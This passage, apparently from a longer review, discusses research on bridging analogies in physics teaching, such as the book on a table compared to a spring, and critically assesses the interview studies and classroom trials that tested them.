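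Gestures and remarks of this kind are indirect evidence about what someone is imagining, and Clement offers the explanation as a hypothesis. In a more recent review, *Multiple Levels of Heuristic Reasoning Processes in Scientific Model Construction* (2022), he still describes analogy and the other strategies as heuristics, worth trying but not guaranteed to work. He defends detailed case studies as a way to find out which strategies exist while there is too little theory to test on large numbers of people.

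### Turning the experts' method into a lesson

An expert who doubts an analogy can invent a bridging case, but a student who doubts the teacher's analogy has less reason to make the effort. When bridging is used in teaching, the teacher therefore supplies the cases and the student judges them.

In the procedure from Clement's 1986 paper, the teacher first asks about the target, a concrete case such as the book on the table, and gets students to state the view that conflicts with physics. Next the teacher brings in an anchor, here the hand on the spring, and students discuss how the two cases are alike and how they differ. Many will still say that the table isn't like the spring, so the teacher then introduces a bridge. If students see the bridge as like only one of the two cases, the teacher can add another bridge in the remaining gap, as the doughnut solver did when he put a hexagon between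 the square and the circle.

The order matters because students' objections show which bridging case they need. A student who says "but you can see the spring move" needs a case in which the movement is hard to see. A student who objects that a hand, unlike a book, is alive needs a case with a book in place of the hand. A teacher who presented all the cases at once would have to guess which difference was causing the trouble.

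In the classroom lesson Clement describes, the hand on the spring comes first, then a book on a foam pad, a book on a thin flexible board and finally the book on the table. This part takes about twenty-five minutes, and the teacher asks questions about each case without giving the answers.

Going from the hand on the spring to the book on the foam removes the person, but the foam is still visibly squashed. A student who thinks that only living things push, or that the spring pushes because someone is provoking it, is likely to object at this step. Replacing the foam with a board changes squashing into bending, and the board already looks like a thin table. Going from the board to the table makes the bending too small to see. Each step changes roughly one thing that a student might object to, whereas going straight from the spring to the table changes them all.

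Brown and Clement used a similar chain when they tutored a student they call Mark. It also had a flexible board, but another case was a hand pressing on a book that rests on a spring. The hand still does the pressing, but now the book touches the spring. Once a student accepts that the spring pushes up on the book, the tutor can ask what happens when the hand lets go and only the book's weight is left. The spring rises a little but remains compressed, so it must still be pushing.

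Clement found that some students moved towards the physicist's view after each major part of the lesson, including the anchor and the bridges, so a teacher cannot rely on any one step to persuade the whole class. In the early trials, the bridges led to an unusual amount of argument in class. Clement reported that they helped many students believe the analogy, though he was then still collecting the data to confirm this.

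### The same push at every stiffness

The chain for the book on the table ends in a true conclusion, and the physics shows why. Put a book of mass m on any springy support. The book's weight is mg, where g is 9.8 newtons per kilogram, and a support of stiffness k that has sunk a distance x pushes up with kx. Once the book is at rest, the two are equal:

kx = mg

A support of stiffness k sinks a distance x = mg/k under a book of mass m. The upward force on the book is kx = k × mg/k. The k cancels, so the force equals the book's weight, mg, however stiff the support is.

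The stiffnesses below are only illustrative, and the book has a mass of one kilogram.

| Support | Stiffness (newtons per metre) | Distance it sinks | Upward force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft spring | 200 | 4.9 cm | 9.8 newtons |
| Foam pad | 1,000 | 9.8 mm | 9.8 newtons |
| Flexible board | 5,000 | 2 mm | 9.8 newtons |
| Table | 1,000,000 | 0.01 mm | 9.8 newtons |

From the first row of the table to the last, the stiffness rises by a factor of 5,000 and the distance falls by the same factor, so their product stays the same. Making the support stiffer is thus a conserving transformation, meaning that it leaves the upward force unchanged. The teacher could add any number of cases with stiffness between that of the board and the table, and the support would push up on the book with the same force in each. A student who accepts that the board pushes up but denies that the table does would have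 to say how stiff a support must be before it stops pushing, and why the book doesn't fall when it does.

Real foam doesn't follow Hooke's law closely, but the argument works for any support that pushes harder the further it sinks, up to the point where it can hold the book.

The chain can lead students into one mistake. They learn from the spring that more squashing means more push. If they apply this across the whole chain, they will conclude that the table pushes 5,000 times less than the spring, which is hardly a push at all. The rule is true for a single spring, but the supports in the chain differ in stiffness. A teacher can guard against the mistake by asking, for each support, whether the book is still falling. If it isn't, the support must be pushing up as hard as the Earth pulls down.

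The step from the board to the table also depends on the fact that tables bend, which students can't see. The lesson therefore includes a discrepant event, a demonstration whose result contradicts what students expect. The teacher lays a mirror flat on a desk and shines a beam of light off it onto the wall. When someone stands on the desk, the spot of light moves down the wall. Tilting a mirror turns the reflected beam through twice the angle, so a tilt of about a twentieth of a degree moves the spot about a centimetre on a wall 5 metres away.

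The demonstration uses a person because a book would hardly move the spot. With the stiffness in the table above, a 70-kilogram person would push the desk down by about 0.7 millimetres, 70 times as far as the book does. Students see the desk bend under the person, but they still have to accept that it bends a little under a book.

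## Why a learner accepts or rejects the analogy

Brown and Clement tutored a student they call Tom on two physics problems in separate interviews, and analogies changed his mind about only one of them. One problem was a puck sliding across a floor, which slows down because the floor exerts a backward force of friction on it. The tutor used two hairbrushes with intermeshed bristles and a magnified view of the floor, and Tom came to accept the force. The other problem was a collision between two billiard balls, which exert equal forces on each other. Tom trusted the anchor, matched it correctly to the balls and felt that the analogy was apt, but he still rated unequal forces 10 out of 10 for how much sense they made to him and equal forces only 3.

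Suppose a ball rolling at 2 metres per second hits an identical stationary ball head-on and stops, and the other ball moves off at 2 metres per second. One ball loses as much speed as the other gains during the same brief contact, so the average forces on the two balls must be equal in size. But most people probably pay more attention to how one ball seems to do the hitting while the other just gets hit.

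A good anchor and an accepted analogy weren't enough to change Tom's mind about the balls. He was rating how much sense the answer made to him, not whether it was true, so he might well have given the right answer on a test even though the analogy hadn't made it believable. He wasn't necessarily being inconsistent, since a person can find a comparison apt without thinking it holds in every respect.

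### Shared relations and implausible conclusions

Structure mapping, probably the most influential theory of analogy, comes from the psychologist Dedre Gentner. In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) argued that people interpret an analogy by rules that depend on how their knowledge is organised, not on its subject matter. They carry over the relations between objects and leave behind the objects' own attributes. When learners compare a table to a bed spring, for example, they don't conclude that the table is made of coiled steel. They carry over the relations: something presses on the spring, the pressing shortens it, and the shortening makes it push back.

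When people compare two cases, each object in one can match only one object in the other, and if two relations match, the objects they connect must match as well. They also prefer to carry over a connected system of relations, such as a chain of causes, instead of isolated ones. Once they have lined up the two cases, they add to the target whatever part of the pattern it lacks, which for the book on the table is the upward push.

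A conclusion drawn by analogy can still be wrong, so people have to evaluate it. According to Gentner's *Analogy* (2025), the conclusion must be consistent with the mapping and must not contradict what the person already knows about the target. If the person has a goal, the conclusion should also be relevant to it. Tom's trouble with the billiard balls fits this account if he drew the right conclusion from the analogy and then found that it conflicted with what he already believed about collisions.

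Smith and Gentner (2010), in *Structural Constraints and Real-World Plausibility in Analogical Inference*, tested what people do when an analogy leads to an implausible conclusion. In one example, a sandcastle crumbles when a boy kicks its base. Students then read that either a wrecking ball or a tennis ball hits the foundation of a building. The conclusion is either that the building collapses, as the sandcastle did, or that it stays standing. Nineteen undergraduates each judged eight such analogies, seeing only one version of each.

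When a conclusion fitted the analogy and was plausible, the students agreed 89% of the time that it followed. When it fitted but was implausible, as with the tennis ball that demolishes a building, they agreed only 50% of the time. They accepted just 9% of the conclusions that didn't fit. Smith and Gentner instead asked a second group of 19 students whether the conclusion would have to follow if the two situations were truly analogous, regardless of whether it could be true. The effect of plausibility disappeared, and these students accepted 91% of the fitting conclusions.

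The students also rated how good each analogy was, from 1 to 7. Across the two experiments, analogies with a fitting and plausible conclusion averaged 5.05, and those with a fitting but implausible conclusion averaged 2.91. So the students could work out what followed from an analogy without believing it, but they tended to blame the analogy for the implausible conclusion. Tom, by contrast, still thought his analogy was apt.

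The students had good reason to be suspicious, since a tennis ball can't knock down a building. Checking a conclusion against what they know about the target is sensible and helps people reject many bad analogies. But a misconception about the target feels just like knowledge, so the same check can also lead them to reject a true conclusion.

Structure mapping therefore allows for a student like Tom, but it doesn't explain why he accepted the conclusion about the puck and resisted the one about the balls.

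### Bristles in the floor

Brown and Clement thought that the hairbrushes gave Tom more than a set of relations to apply to the target. They distinguished an analogy that only helps a learner predict what the target will do from an explanatory model, whose parts the learner believes are actually present in the target.

Some analogies are useful only for prediction. In a circuit with a coil and a capacitor, the current oscillates according to the same equation as a weight on a spring. An engineer can use the spring to predict the current, but nobody thinks the circuit contains a spring. Someone who compares a table to a spring, however, may come to think that the table really is springy.

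The distinction draws on two philosophers of science, Mary Hesse and Rom Harré. Hesse's account, as Gentner summarises it, requires corresponding parts to be similar and causal relations to connect the parts within each case. In the analogy between sound and light, for example, loudness corresponds to brightness and pitch to colour. Harré supplied the phrase "candidates for reality", which Brown and Clement use for elements of the anchor that a learner can imagine at work in the target. As Kapon and diSessa explain the idea, the learner's picture of the target doesn't contain these elements before the analogy.

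On this account, Tom could come to see the floor as having something like bristles, which catch on the puck and push back against it. The magnified view would have helped by showing him where to look for them. The billiard-ball analogy gave him a prediction but apparently no new picture of what happens when the balls touch. Brown and Clement would call its anchor brittle, meaning that the learner can't see its key feature operating in the target.

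Tom was the student in both interviews, so a difference in ability can't explain why one worked and the other didn't. But the problems also differed in what he had to accept. With the puck, he had to accept that a force exists, and with the balls, that two forces are the same size, which may be harder. Brown and Clement offered their explanation as preliminary, based on four tutoring interviews, two of which produced a noticeable change of mind.

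In *Refocusing core intuitions*, Brown (1993) proposes a reason why the added parts matter. Brown divides a student's knowledge into four levels, which Kapon and diSessa illustrate with electric current. The first is verbal knowledge, such as being able to say that current flows only in a complete circuit. The second is a conscious picture, which may include a battery, wires and bulbs. The third consists of assumptions in that picture that the student has never noticed, which can include the assumption that current runs like rainwater in a gutter rather than like water under pressure in a hose. The fourth and deepest level consists of core intuitions about causes, such as the idea that some things are agents, which start events, and others only undergo them.

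Brown thinks that core intuitions are especially hard to dislodge, so it is better to redirect them. A student who believes that only agents exert forces can keep that belief and change their mind about what counts as an agent, but they need something new in the target to treat as one. Bristles can serve as the agent in a floor, which otherwise seems passive. In a collision, the moving ball already looks like the agent, so an analogy would have to give the student a reason to think that the stationary ball pushes just as hard.

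### True intuitions in the wrong place

Andrea diSessa, an education researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, divides intuitive physical knowledge into much smaller pieces that feel self-explanatory, called phenomenological primitives, or p-prims. One example is the idea that more effort produces more effect and more resistance produces less. People who open a stuck drawer by pulling harder don't usually wonder why that worked.

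A p-prim works in some situations and misleads people in others. Tom may have applied the idea about effort to the collision by thinking of the moving ball as making the effort. That application is wrong, but a related one is correct. If the balls approach each other faster, the forces on both balls are larger.

Smith, diSessa and Roschelle (1993), in *Misconceptions Reconceived*, argue that the most stubborn misconceptions grow out of knowledge that works well elsewhere, so learning isn't a matter of replacing misconceptions with correct ideas. In one of their examples, some children said that 4/6 is greater than 6/9 because sixths are larger than ninths. Sixths are larger, but the fractions are equal, and the rule works only when the numerators are the same. Older students who had mastered fractions used the same rule but knew when they could rely on it.

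Smith and colleagues reinterpret a published comparison of an expert and a novice solving a physics problem. In the problem, a small cart sits on top of a large cart and is tied by a string over a pulley to another small cart hanging at the side. Both people had to say what push on the large cart would keep the small ones from moving relative to it. The novice thought that the wind might hold back the cart on top. The expert used a "pseudoforce", a force that appears in the calculation when you treat an accelerating cart as if it were at rest. According to Smith and colleagues, both had the same intuition that something must balance the weight of the hanging cart, but the expert also knew a legitimate way to apply it.

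Intuitions of this kind can also lead people to conclusions they find implausible. In a classroom exercise, diSessa asked education graduate students who hadn't studied physics what keeps a bicycle frame from falling. They often began by saying that the spokes below the hub hold it up, as the lower books in a pile hold up the top one. But a plucked spoke vibrates like a stretched rubber band, which shows that it is under tension, and such thin spokes would crumple if they had to carry a load from above. The students eventually concluded that the hub must hang from the spokes above it. This seemed very odd to them at first, but most came to feel the argument forced them to accept it. Smith and colleagues give no counts, so the exercise illustrates what can happen but is little evidence of how often it does.

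Brown and diSessa would therefore both advise a teacher to keep the student's intuitions and change where they apply. Smith and colleagues describe Brown and Clement as exceptions among misconceptions researchers because they explicitly give some of students' prior ideas a productive role. But a theory of p-prims should also be able to explain why the same analogy works for one student and not for another, and this requires evidence from several students who have seen the same analogy.

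### Jacob, Sara and Adam

Kapon and diSessa collected that evidence by giving different students the same sequence of cases and comparing their reactions, whereas Brown and Clement had compared analogies.

Kapon and diSessa widened the idea of a p-prim to that of an explanatory primitive. This is any piece of knowledge, intuitive or taught, that a person accepts as needing no further explanation, such as the belief that gravity pulls things down. They call a person's confidence in an explanatory primitive its priority, and they separate confidence in the idea itself from confidence that it applies to the case at hand.

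The students handled real objects. The interviewer began with a book on a table, then a book on the student's hand, on a spring and on a flexible board. She then hung a fishing weight from a soft spring and from a very stiff one, which stretched too little for the student to notice easily. This was meant to suggest that a table might differ from the board as the stiff spring differed from the soft one. Next she described the molecular model, with its spring-like bonds. Finally she asked about other cases, including a weight on a rope and a book pressed against a wall, to see whether students would use the model without a prompt. She told them she wanted to understand their reasoning and that they should change their minds only if they were truly convinced.

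All three students at first denied or doubted that the table exerts a force. They all agreed that their hand exerts one, but drew different conclusions from this.

Jacob first assumed that the table exerted no force because "the table doesn't have muscles". When he held up several books, he noticed the effort and described two forces in balance, gravity pulling down and his hand pushing up. He then decided that the table must be doing the same thing. He still couldn't say how it would push, but he was content to assume that there was some deeper explanation. He accepted the conclusion before he had an explanatory model or thought of the table as springy. Not every student needs such a model, at least to accept that the force exists.

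He did build a model later. He thought the stiff spring might be stretching by an amount too small to see, and soon afterwards, before the interviewer had mentioned the molecular model, he suggested that the atoms in the table might be compressing. When she did mention it, he accepted it immediately and then used it to explain how a rope holds up a weight.

Sara said at once that her hand exerted a force, because she was using her muscles to lift the book. A table has no muscles and doesn't move, so she thought the hand was a poor comparison. She was sure that the spring pushed back, and this changed her mind about the table. When the interviewer asked why, she said that the spring could exert a force and agreed that it was inanimate. For a while she still avoided treating the table as an agent, suggesting that it might use some other force, much as gravity comes from the Earth. After comparing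 the two springs, she accepted that the table might deform on a very small scale. She compared the molecular model to a trampoline and drew a rope with little springs inside it.

Adam began much as Jacob had. He could feel himself pushing the book up, and he thought the hand and the table ought to be the same. But he couldn't see how a table would push, so he rejected the comparison, whereas Jacob had left that question for later.

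Adam reasoned well about the other cases. He argued that the flexible board's push must nearly equal the force of the weight, because otherwise the weight would sink further or be thrown into the air. When the interviewer asked why this argument didn't also work for the table, Adam replied that the board was flexible, and the table didn't seem to have a way to exert a force. He saw the intended parallel with the soft and stiff springs, and recalled slow-motion pictures of a tennis ball flattening as it bounces. He considered whether the table might do something similar on a scale too small to see, but remained doubtful.

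When the interviewer introduced the molecular model, the student asked, "This isn't a solid we're still talking about?" He understood the model well enough to give an excellent explanation of the table's push when she asked, but he never used it on his own. When she asked how the floor could push up on a book, he pointed out that the carpet was springy.

Kapon and diSessa explain the difference by what Adam already believed. He treated solid objects as completely rigid, and he needed to identify an agent before he would accept a force. Sara also needed an agent, but she found springiness obvious and was willing to extend it to the table. Adam didn't find it obvious even in a spring, which is why he asked how a spring could "know" its natural length. A failure to map the analogy can't explain his reaction, because he could say how the table was supposed to correspond to the spring.

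Adam also had a good objection: the model explains springiness by comparing molecular bonds to springs, so it can't explain why springs are springy. Kapon and diSessa accept that this is a real flaw. They suggest that a teacher could instead explain how springiness arises from electrical forces that depend on distance. Atoms repel each other when pushed too close together and attract each other when pulled slightly too far apart, so they return to a particular spacing. Another suggestion is to show a student like Adam direct evidence that the table bends, such as the demonstration with a mirror and a beam of light. Adam's interview included neither approach, and either might have convinced him.

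By the end of the interview, Adam said that the table must exert some sort of force, because otherwise the book would fall through it. He would probably have passed a test on only whether the table pushes up. But as he left, he laughed and said that a high school student couldn't fully explain why a book doesn't fall through a desk.

### What three interviews can show

If Kapon and diSessa have interpreted Adam correctly, his case alone is enough to show that a student can understand an analogy and map it correctly without finding the conclusion convincing. Tom's interview about the billiard balls, which involved different physics and different interviewers, supports the same point.

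Of the six students Kapon and diSessa interviewed, only Adam left without a confident understanding of how the table supports the book. Even in a random sample, one in six would be compatible with a true share of such students anywhere from under 1% to about 64%, and these six weren't a random sample. The five high school students were taking an advanced chemistry course, and their teachers considered all six good students.

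Kapon and diSessa chose three of the six students for close analysis. They left out one because the interview was in another language, one because the student had already studied Newtonian mechanics on a summer course, and one because the student kept trying to get the correct answers from the interviewer. These reasons are sensible, but the remaining students were all new to the physics and happy to think aloud, unlike some students in a classroom.

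A bigger concern is that the theory came from the same interviews it explains. Kapon and diSessa noticed that one student had reacted differently, looked for p-prims that might explain this, and then went back through the transcripts with the broader idea of explanatory primitives. They had rules to limit how freely they interpreted what students said. For instance, they looked for at least three or four uses of an idea in various contexts before counting it as an explanatory primitive, and they compared their findings with intuitions other researchers had documented. These checks make the readings more credible, but they don't show that the theory can predict how a new student will react.

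They also admit that their measure of priority is coarse and that they often couldn't separate a student's doubts about an idea from doubts about whether it applied. The explanation risks being circular, because a researcher could infer from Adam's rejection of the springy table that springiness has low priority for him, and then use that low priority to explain the rejection. The order of events reduces this risk somewhat. Adam questioned whether a spring knows its natural length about ten minutes into the interview, and heard about the molecular model only about ten minutes later. Jacob and Sara were using springiness confidently before they heard of the model. A stronger test would measure students' confidence in rigidity and springiness and predict who will resist the analogy before teaching it.

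### When another bridge would not help

Kapon and diSessa criticise Brown and Clement on similar grounds. They think that saying an analogy failed because its anchor was brittle, or because its parts weren't candidates for reality, only redescribes the failure. They would rather identify the beliefs that led the student to reject those parts. This criticism seems right, but Brown and Clement's distinction is still useful to a teacher, who can try to make the hidden parts of the target visible without knowing exactly which beliefs caused the rejection.

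The accounts overlap on mapping. Kapon and diSessa present their model as an addition to structure mapping, and they saw their students match up the two cases much as Gentner's theory predicts. Gentner, in turn, says that people check a conclusion against what they know about the target. The accounts differ on how much of the explanation belongs in that check. Structure mapping describes the matching in detail and the check less fully, while Kapon and diSessa think the check often decides whether the student accepts the analogy.

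A teacher's next step depends on why the student rejects the analogy. If the student can't see how the spring corresponds to the table, a bridging analogy may supply the missing connection. If the student sees the correspondence but believes that tables are rigid, the teacher needs to address that belief.

To find out which problem a student has, a teacher can borrow Smith and Gentner's reworded question and ask what would follow if the table really were like the spring, and only then ask whether the student believes it. A student who can't answer the first question needs help with the comparison. Adam could answer it, and he already agreed that springs, flexible boards and carpets push back, so another flexible object would probably have made little difference to him.

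## What classroom and tutoring experiments found

Interviews like Adam's show how a student can resist an analogy, but finding out how many students a bridging lesson helps, and whether it helps more than another lesson would, takes a comparison group. Researchers first set one up with the 14 high school students, out of 21 interviewed, who denied that a table pushes up on a book.

### Two texts about the same force

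Brown and Clement (1987) divided the 14 students into two matched groups, presumably of seven each. Every student thought aloud while working through a written explanation. One group's text used bridging analogies. Clement describes the other group's text as a passage of similar length, from a well-known and innovative physics textbook, that stated Newton's third law and then gave many concrete examples. Afterwards, the bridging group did significantly better on the book-on-the-table problem and on transfer problems, which call for the same idea in a new setting. They also rated their text as more understandable and believable.

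This comparison is fairly clean because neither group had a teacher or a class discussion, and the rival text was respectable. With groups this small, only a large difference can be statistically significant. On a single right-or-wrong question, the groups would have to differ by at least five students out of seven to reach significance. The advantage in this sample was therefore probably large, but significant results from small samples tend to exaggerate the true effect.

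The bridging text had an advantage because it was written for the very problem used in the test, while the textbook passage covered the third law in general. The transfer problems partly offset this. The texts also differed in more than the bridges, since the bridging text was meant to help readers picture the table as springy, while the textbook passage concentrated on examples.

Three reports very probably describe this one experiment on 14 students, and could easily be mistaken for three experiments. Brown's (1987) doctoral dissertation, *Using analogies and examples to help students overcome misconceptions in physics*, compares the same two teaching strategies. Brown (1992), in *Using examples and analogies to remediate misconceptions in physics*, concludes that stating a principle and supporting it with examples may not work on students who hold a misconception. Clement writes that the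 students in the 1992 study were chemistry students who hadn't taken physics and who worked through the texts aloud, which closely matches the 1987 experiment.

In *Facilitating conceptual change using analogies and explanatory models*, Brown (1994) had 40 new students who denied the table's push read a bridging explanation and write answers to questions placed throughout it. As the earlier interviews had suggested, their answers indicated that students may reject a comparison that seems apt to a scientist, and may then need a bridge. The analogies may also need to give the student a mechanism, here the table's microscopic springiness. The study had no comparison group, so it is evidence of how students respond to a bridging text, not of how much more they learn from it.

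### Nine classes in three schools

The main classroom trial was much larger. Clement (1987), in *Overcoming Students' Misconceptions in Physics*, reports on five lessons covering forces from static objects, friction, and Newton's third law for moving objects. Two teachers at one high school taught the lessons to five classes, with 82 students in all. The control group of 50 students, in four classes at two other schools, took their normal physics course. All the students were taking physics for the first time.

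The friction lesson had the same target as Tom's interview, a puck sliding across a floor. Students began with two single bristles catching on each other, went on to two whole brushes, and then considered a model of the floor as very rough when magnified. At the end, they had to give the direction of the force that holds up a book when someone presses it against a wall with a ruler. (The force is friction, and it points upwards.)

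In the third-law lesson, students first thought about squeezing a spring between their hands, then about a spring pushing two carts apart, and then about a cart running into another cart with a spring on it. For the final demonstration, two students on carts collided while holding bathroom scales in front of them. The scale readings were rough, but over several trials they supported the idea that the forces are equal.

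Both groups took the same test just before the first special lesson and again about six months later, two months after the last one. The delay is one of the trial's best features, because students often learn an answer and then lose it. Clement cites a study by Tsai and Chang (2005) of ninth graders learning why there are seasons. Right after the lessons, students who had seen evidence against their own explanation did about as well as a control group, but the control group's answers later got worse as the old misconceptions came back.

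Clement (1993) reports a second set of results in *Using bridging analogies and anchoring intuitions to deal with students' preconceptions*, and Stephens and Clement repeat some of these figures. The table shows both sets, with gains in percentage points. The last column is the difference between the two groups' gains.

| Topic | Year of report | Bridging classes, before and after | Gain | Control gain | Difference |
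|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forces from static objects | 1987 | 18.8% to 80.5% | 61.7 | 24.0 | 37.7 |
| Friction | 1987 | 27.5% to 68.0% | 40.5 | 12.5 | 28.0 |
| Third law, moving objects | 1987 | 18.7% to 75.0% | 56.3 | 2.7 | 53.6 |
| Normal forces | 1993 | 24.7% to 79.2% | 54.5 | 28.2 | 26.3 |
| Third law, collisions | 1993 | 26.0% to 70.2% | 44.2 | 14.5 | 29.7 |

These differences are large. On the whole test in the 1987 report, the bridging classes gained 47.0 points and the control classes 12.5. The gap was more than two standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much individual students' gains varied). If the gains followed a bell curve, the average student in the bridging classes improved more than about 99% of the control students did.

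In the control classes, which took an ordinary physics course, a fair number of students came to accept that static objects exert forces. But on Newton's third law for moving objects, the 1987 control group gained only 2.7 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The bridging lesson was therefore compared against a very low standard.

The 1987 and 1993 reports come from the same group and describe the same lessons, and the students may well overlap, so the two shouldn't count as separate successes. The later figures are also noticeably lower. For the third law, the bridging classes' advantage over the control group is 54 points in the 1987 report and 30 in the 1993 report. Both are large leads, but their size evidently depends on details such as which questions and students the researchers included.

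The 1987 lesson started from one spring squeezed between two hands, and its students gained 56 points. Stephens and Clement later described this anchor as brittle, and their repaired version, with two springs and a board, is associated with a gain of 44 points. The two gains aren't strictly comparable, but they are not evidence that the better anchor produced better scores.

### Whether the groups were comparable

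Clement worked with the classes that were available and did not assign them at random. The two groups' average scores on the first test were almost identical, 5.63 points for the bridging classes and 5.62 for the control classes. But the groups had different teachers in different schools. The school with the bridging lessons and one control school had separate honours and standard classes, and the other control school did not.

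To allow for this, Clement made a second comparison that was deliberately unfavourable to the bridging lessons. It set 46 students in the lower-level bridging classes, whose teacher was fairly new to physics, against 23 students in the control school without separate levels, whose teacher had a reputation as a master. The lower-level classes still gained 46.3 points, against 16.3 for the control students. Abler students or a more experienced teacher can't easily explain that gap.

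The students in a class also aren't independent of each other, because they share a teacher and hear the same arguments, so nine classes provide less information than 132 separate students. If differences between classes accounted for a fifth of the variation in gains, the test statistic for the overall comparison would fall from 12.7 to about 6.6, which is still far larger than chance is likely to produce.

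So luck is a poor explanation of the result. A systematic difference between the groups is a more serious possibility. All the bridging classes were in one school, so no calculation can separate the effect of the lessons from that of the school. The control classes may also have spent much less time on these questions. A normal physics course might mention in one sentence that a table pushes up on a book, while the bridging classes argued about it for most of a lesson.

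The test also favours the bridging classes, because the same researchers designed the lessons and wrote the questions, and they aimed both at the same misconceptions. This was reasonable, since they wanted to know whether the misconceptions had gone. Some questions required students to apply the ideas to unfamiliar cases, and Clement says that the bridging classes did not score highly on all of these. He also warns that multiple-choice tests are a crude measure of understanding and that interviews would be more accurate. For example, a multiple-choice test might not reveal that Adam, who could explain the table's push, didn't believe the explanation.

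### Bridges, arguments, atoms and a beam of light

Even if the lessons caused the whole gain, the bridging analogies may not have caused all of it. The lesson on the book on the table also included a long class discussion, the model of atoms with spring-like bonds, and the discrepant event with the beam of light and the desk. The control classes didn't get these either, at least not in this form.

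Predictions followed by class discussion, the model of atoms and bonds, and the beam of light could each plausibly change students' minds without a bridging analogy. Clement's review cites work by Inagaki and Hatano (1977), who found that students can understand more when each of them has to commit to a prediction before the class discusses an experiment. The model supplies a mechanism, and the beam of light is direct evidence that a desk bends.

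There is also reason to doubt that the discrepant event accounted for most of the lesson's effect. Chinn and Brewer (1998), whom Clement also cites, catalogued how students respond to data that contradict their beliefs. Some ignore the data, and others don't notice any conflict. This fits Johsua and Dupin's finding that few students changed their minds when they saw the current measured on both sides of a bulb. So the beam of light alone probably wouldn't have been enough for most students.

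Clement meant the parts of a lesson to work together. He thought an analogy alone can leave the old misconception in place, and students may return to it later, so a lesson should also challenge the misconception. In the 1993 article, he therefore argues that the lessons have a more complex structure than a simple model of analogy would suggest. This is a sensible way to design a lesson, but it makes the contribution of bridges harder to isolate in an experiment.

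Clement responded to the difficulty by pointing out that some students changed their minds after each major part of the lesson, from the anchor to the discrepant event. The flexible board usually provoked the most discussion, and a number of students switched at that point, about 35 minutes into the lesson. He therefore hypothesised that each technique helped some of the students.

Some students changed their minds while arguing about the board, before they had seen the beam of light. This counts against the beam being the only cause, and it makes it unlikely that the bridging analogies had no effect.

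But it can't show how much the bridges added. Suppose eight students in a class of thirty change their minds at the flexible board. Without the board, the beam of light might have persuaded all eight anyway. Or the students who switched later might have done so only because the board had prepared them, in which case leaving it out would have kept more than eight from changing their minds. The timing looks the same in both cases. The order of the parts was also fixed, so a student who switched at the board had already spent half an hour listening to other people's arguments.

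A direct test of the intermediate cases would give some classes the full lesson and others the same lesson without those cases, filling the time with more discussion of the spring and the table. Clement's trial had no such comparison group. The experiment with two texts comes closer, because it found an advantage for the bridging text without a teacher or class discussion. But that text also included the springy picture of the table, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the picture from the effect of the bridges.

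### A bridging lesson about levers that failed

The most useful negative result comes from the University of Massachusetts. Zietsman (1991), in *Case studies of cycles in developing a physics lesson*, taught seventh graders about levers in tutoring interviews. The first version was essentially a bridging lesson, which started from intuitive anchors and led through intermediate cases to a target. Zietsman compared tests from before and after the lesson and found no difference between these students and a control group.

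Researchers interviewed the students about the lesson and both tests, so the groups were presumably small and a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed. But the lesson was by people who knew the method well, the physics was simple, and any advantage was still much smaller than the one in the mechanics classes.

Zietsman then revised the lesson considerably, giving a large role to extreme cases. A simple example shows why these might help. If you hold one end of a light plank, the other end rests on a support, and a load of 300 newtons sits in the middle, you carry 150 newtons. It isn't obvious what happens if the load moves a little, but the extremes are easy. You carry nothing when the load is right above the support, and all 300 newtons when it is right above your hands. So the support must carry part of the load, and its share grows as the load gets closer to it.

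Students in the second experiment did significantly better than those in the first bridging group. They changed more of their ideas about simple levers and applied those ideas better to complicated ones. The test problems included nail clippers, nutcrackers and a revolving door. Reasoning from extremes also helped correct the belief that a fulcrum, the point on which a lever turns, does not push. This belief is nearly the same as the misconception about the table.

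The second experiment doesn't show that extreme cases are better than bridges. The revised lesson still contained a bridging sequence, and Zietsman had changed other things. The comparison was also with the earlier bridging group rather than a new control group. Two of the interviews were unsuccessful even with the revised lesson.

Zietsman credits the extreme cases with helping students to construct a mechanism for themselves. If that is right, the first lesson may have failed because it linked one lever to another without showing why any of them worked. Tom's billiard-ball example failed in a similar way, and the results from Brown's 40 students are consistent with this explanation. Zietsman's account would also mean that the book-on-the-table lesson succeeds partly because the spring is both an easy anchor and a fairly accurate model of what happens inside a table. Few other topics are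 likely to have an anchor that is both.

### Trials in Turkey

The trials furthest from the Massachusetts group come from Turkey. Yılmaz (2007), in *Finding Anchoring Analogies to Help Students' Misconceptions in Physics*, taught Newton's third law to second-year students at two public universities. The study had 308 students, more than twice as many as Clement's trial, and randomly assigned whole classes to bridging analogies or traditional teaching. After three weeks, the bridging classes had significantly fewer misconceptions than the other classes, but no better attitudes towards the third law.

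This trial improved on Clement's in several ways. The same instructors taught both kinds of class, so a good teacher would have raised the scores in both. Observers used a checklist to confirm that the two kinds of lesson differed. Yılmaz also developed a three-tier test, in which students normally give an answer, a reason and how sure they are. Having students give reasons might help identify someone like Dorothy, who was right about the loose spring only because the situation was symmetrical.

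The random assignment is less powerful than the number of students suggests. One instructor had one bridging class and one traditional class, and the other had two of each. If chance decided which of an instructor's classes got which method, there were only 2 × 6 = 12 possible arrangements. Even if the methods were equally good, the arrangement most favourable to bridging would come up one time in 12, or about 8% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. An analysis that treats the 308 students as independent can produce much stronger significance, but it assumes that a student's class makes no difference.

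The instructors also had a stake in the outcome. Yılmaz taught four of the six classes, and Almer Abak, who had already published on bridging analogies with Yılmaz, helped run the study at the other university. The students took the second test at the end of the three weeks, without the two-month delay used in Clement's trial, so the result doesn't show whether the improvement lasted.

The other Turkish studies are by the same circle of researchers. Abak, Eryılmaz and colleagues (2001), in *Effects of Bridging Analogies on Students' Misconceptions About Gravity and Inertia*, tested 67 ninth graders before and after bridging lessons. This seems to have been the pilot for a later trial with 119 high school students, in which three weeks of bridging lessons reduced misconceptions in mechanics. A paper by Yılmaz and Eryılmaz (2009) is based on part of the 2007 dissertation, so it doesn't report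 a separate trial.

The Turkish work still adds evidence for the method, because people who hadn't designed the original lessons made their own versions, in another language and partly for older students, and those lessons worked. The evidence would be stronger if teachers with no stake in the method had taught them.

### Whether several analogies are better than one

A bridging lesson uses several analogies in a row. Clement summarises two studies relevant to whether the number of analogies matters, though neither is about bridging in the strict sense.

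Chiu and Lin (2005) found that students learned significantly more from several analogies than from one, but only if the analogies were complementary, meaning each dealt with a different aspect of the target. Students given several similar analogies learned no more than those given one. For example, in teaching electric circuits, a train on a circular track helps explain why the current is the same all the way round, and water pressure helps explain what the battery does. A bicycle chain would mostly repeat what the train explains.

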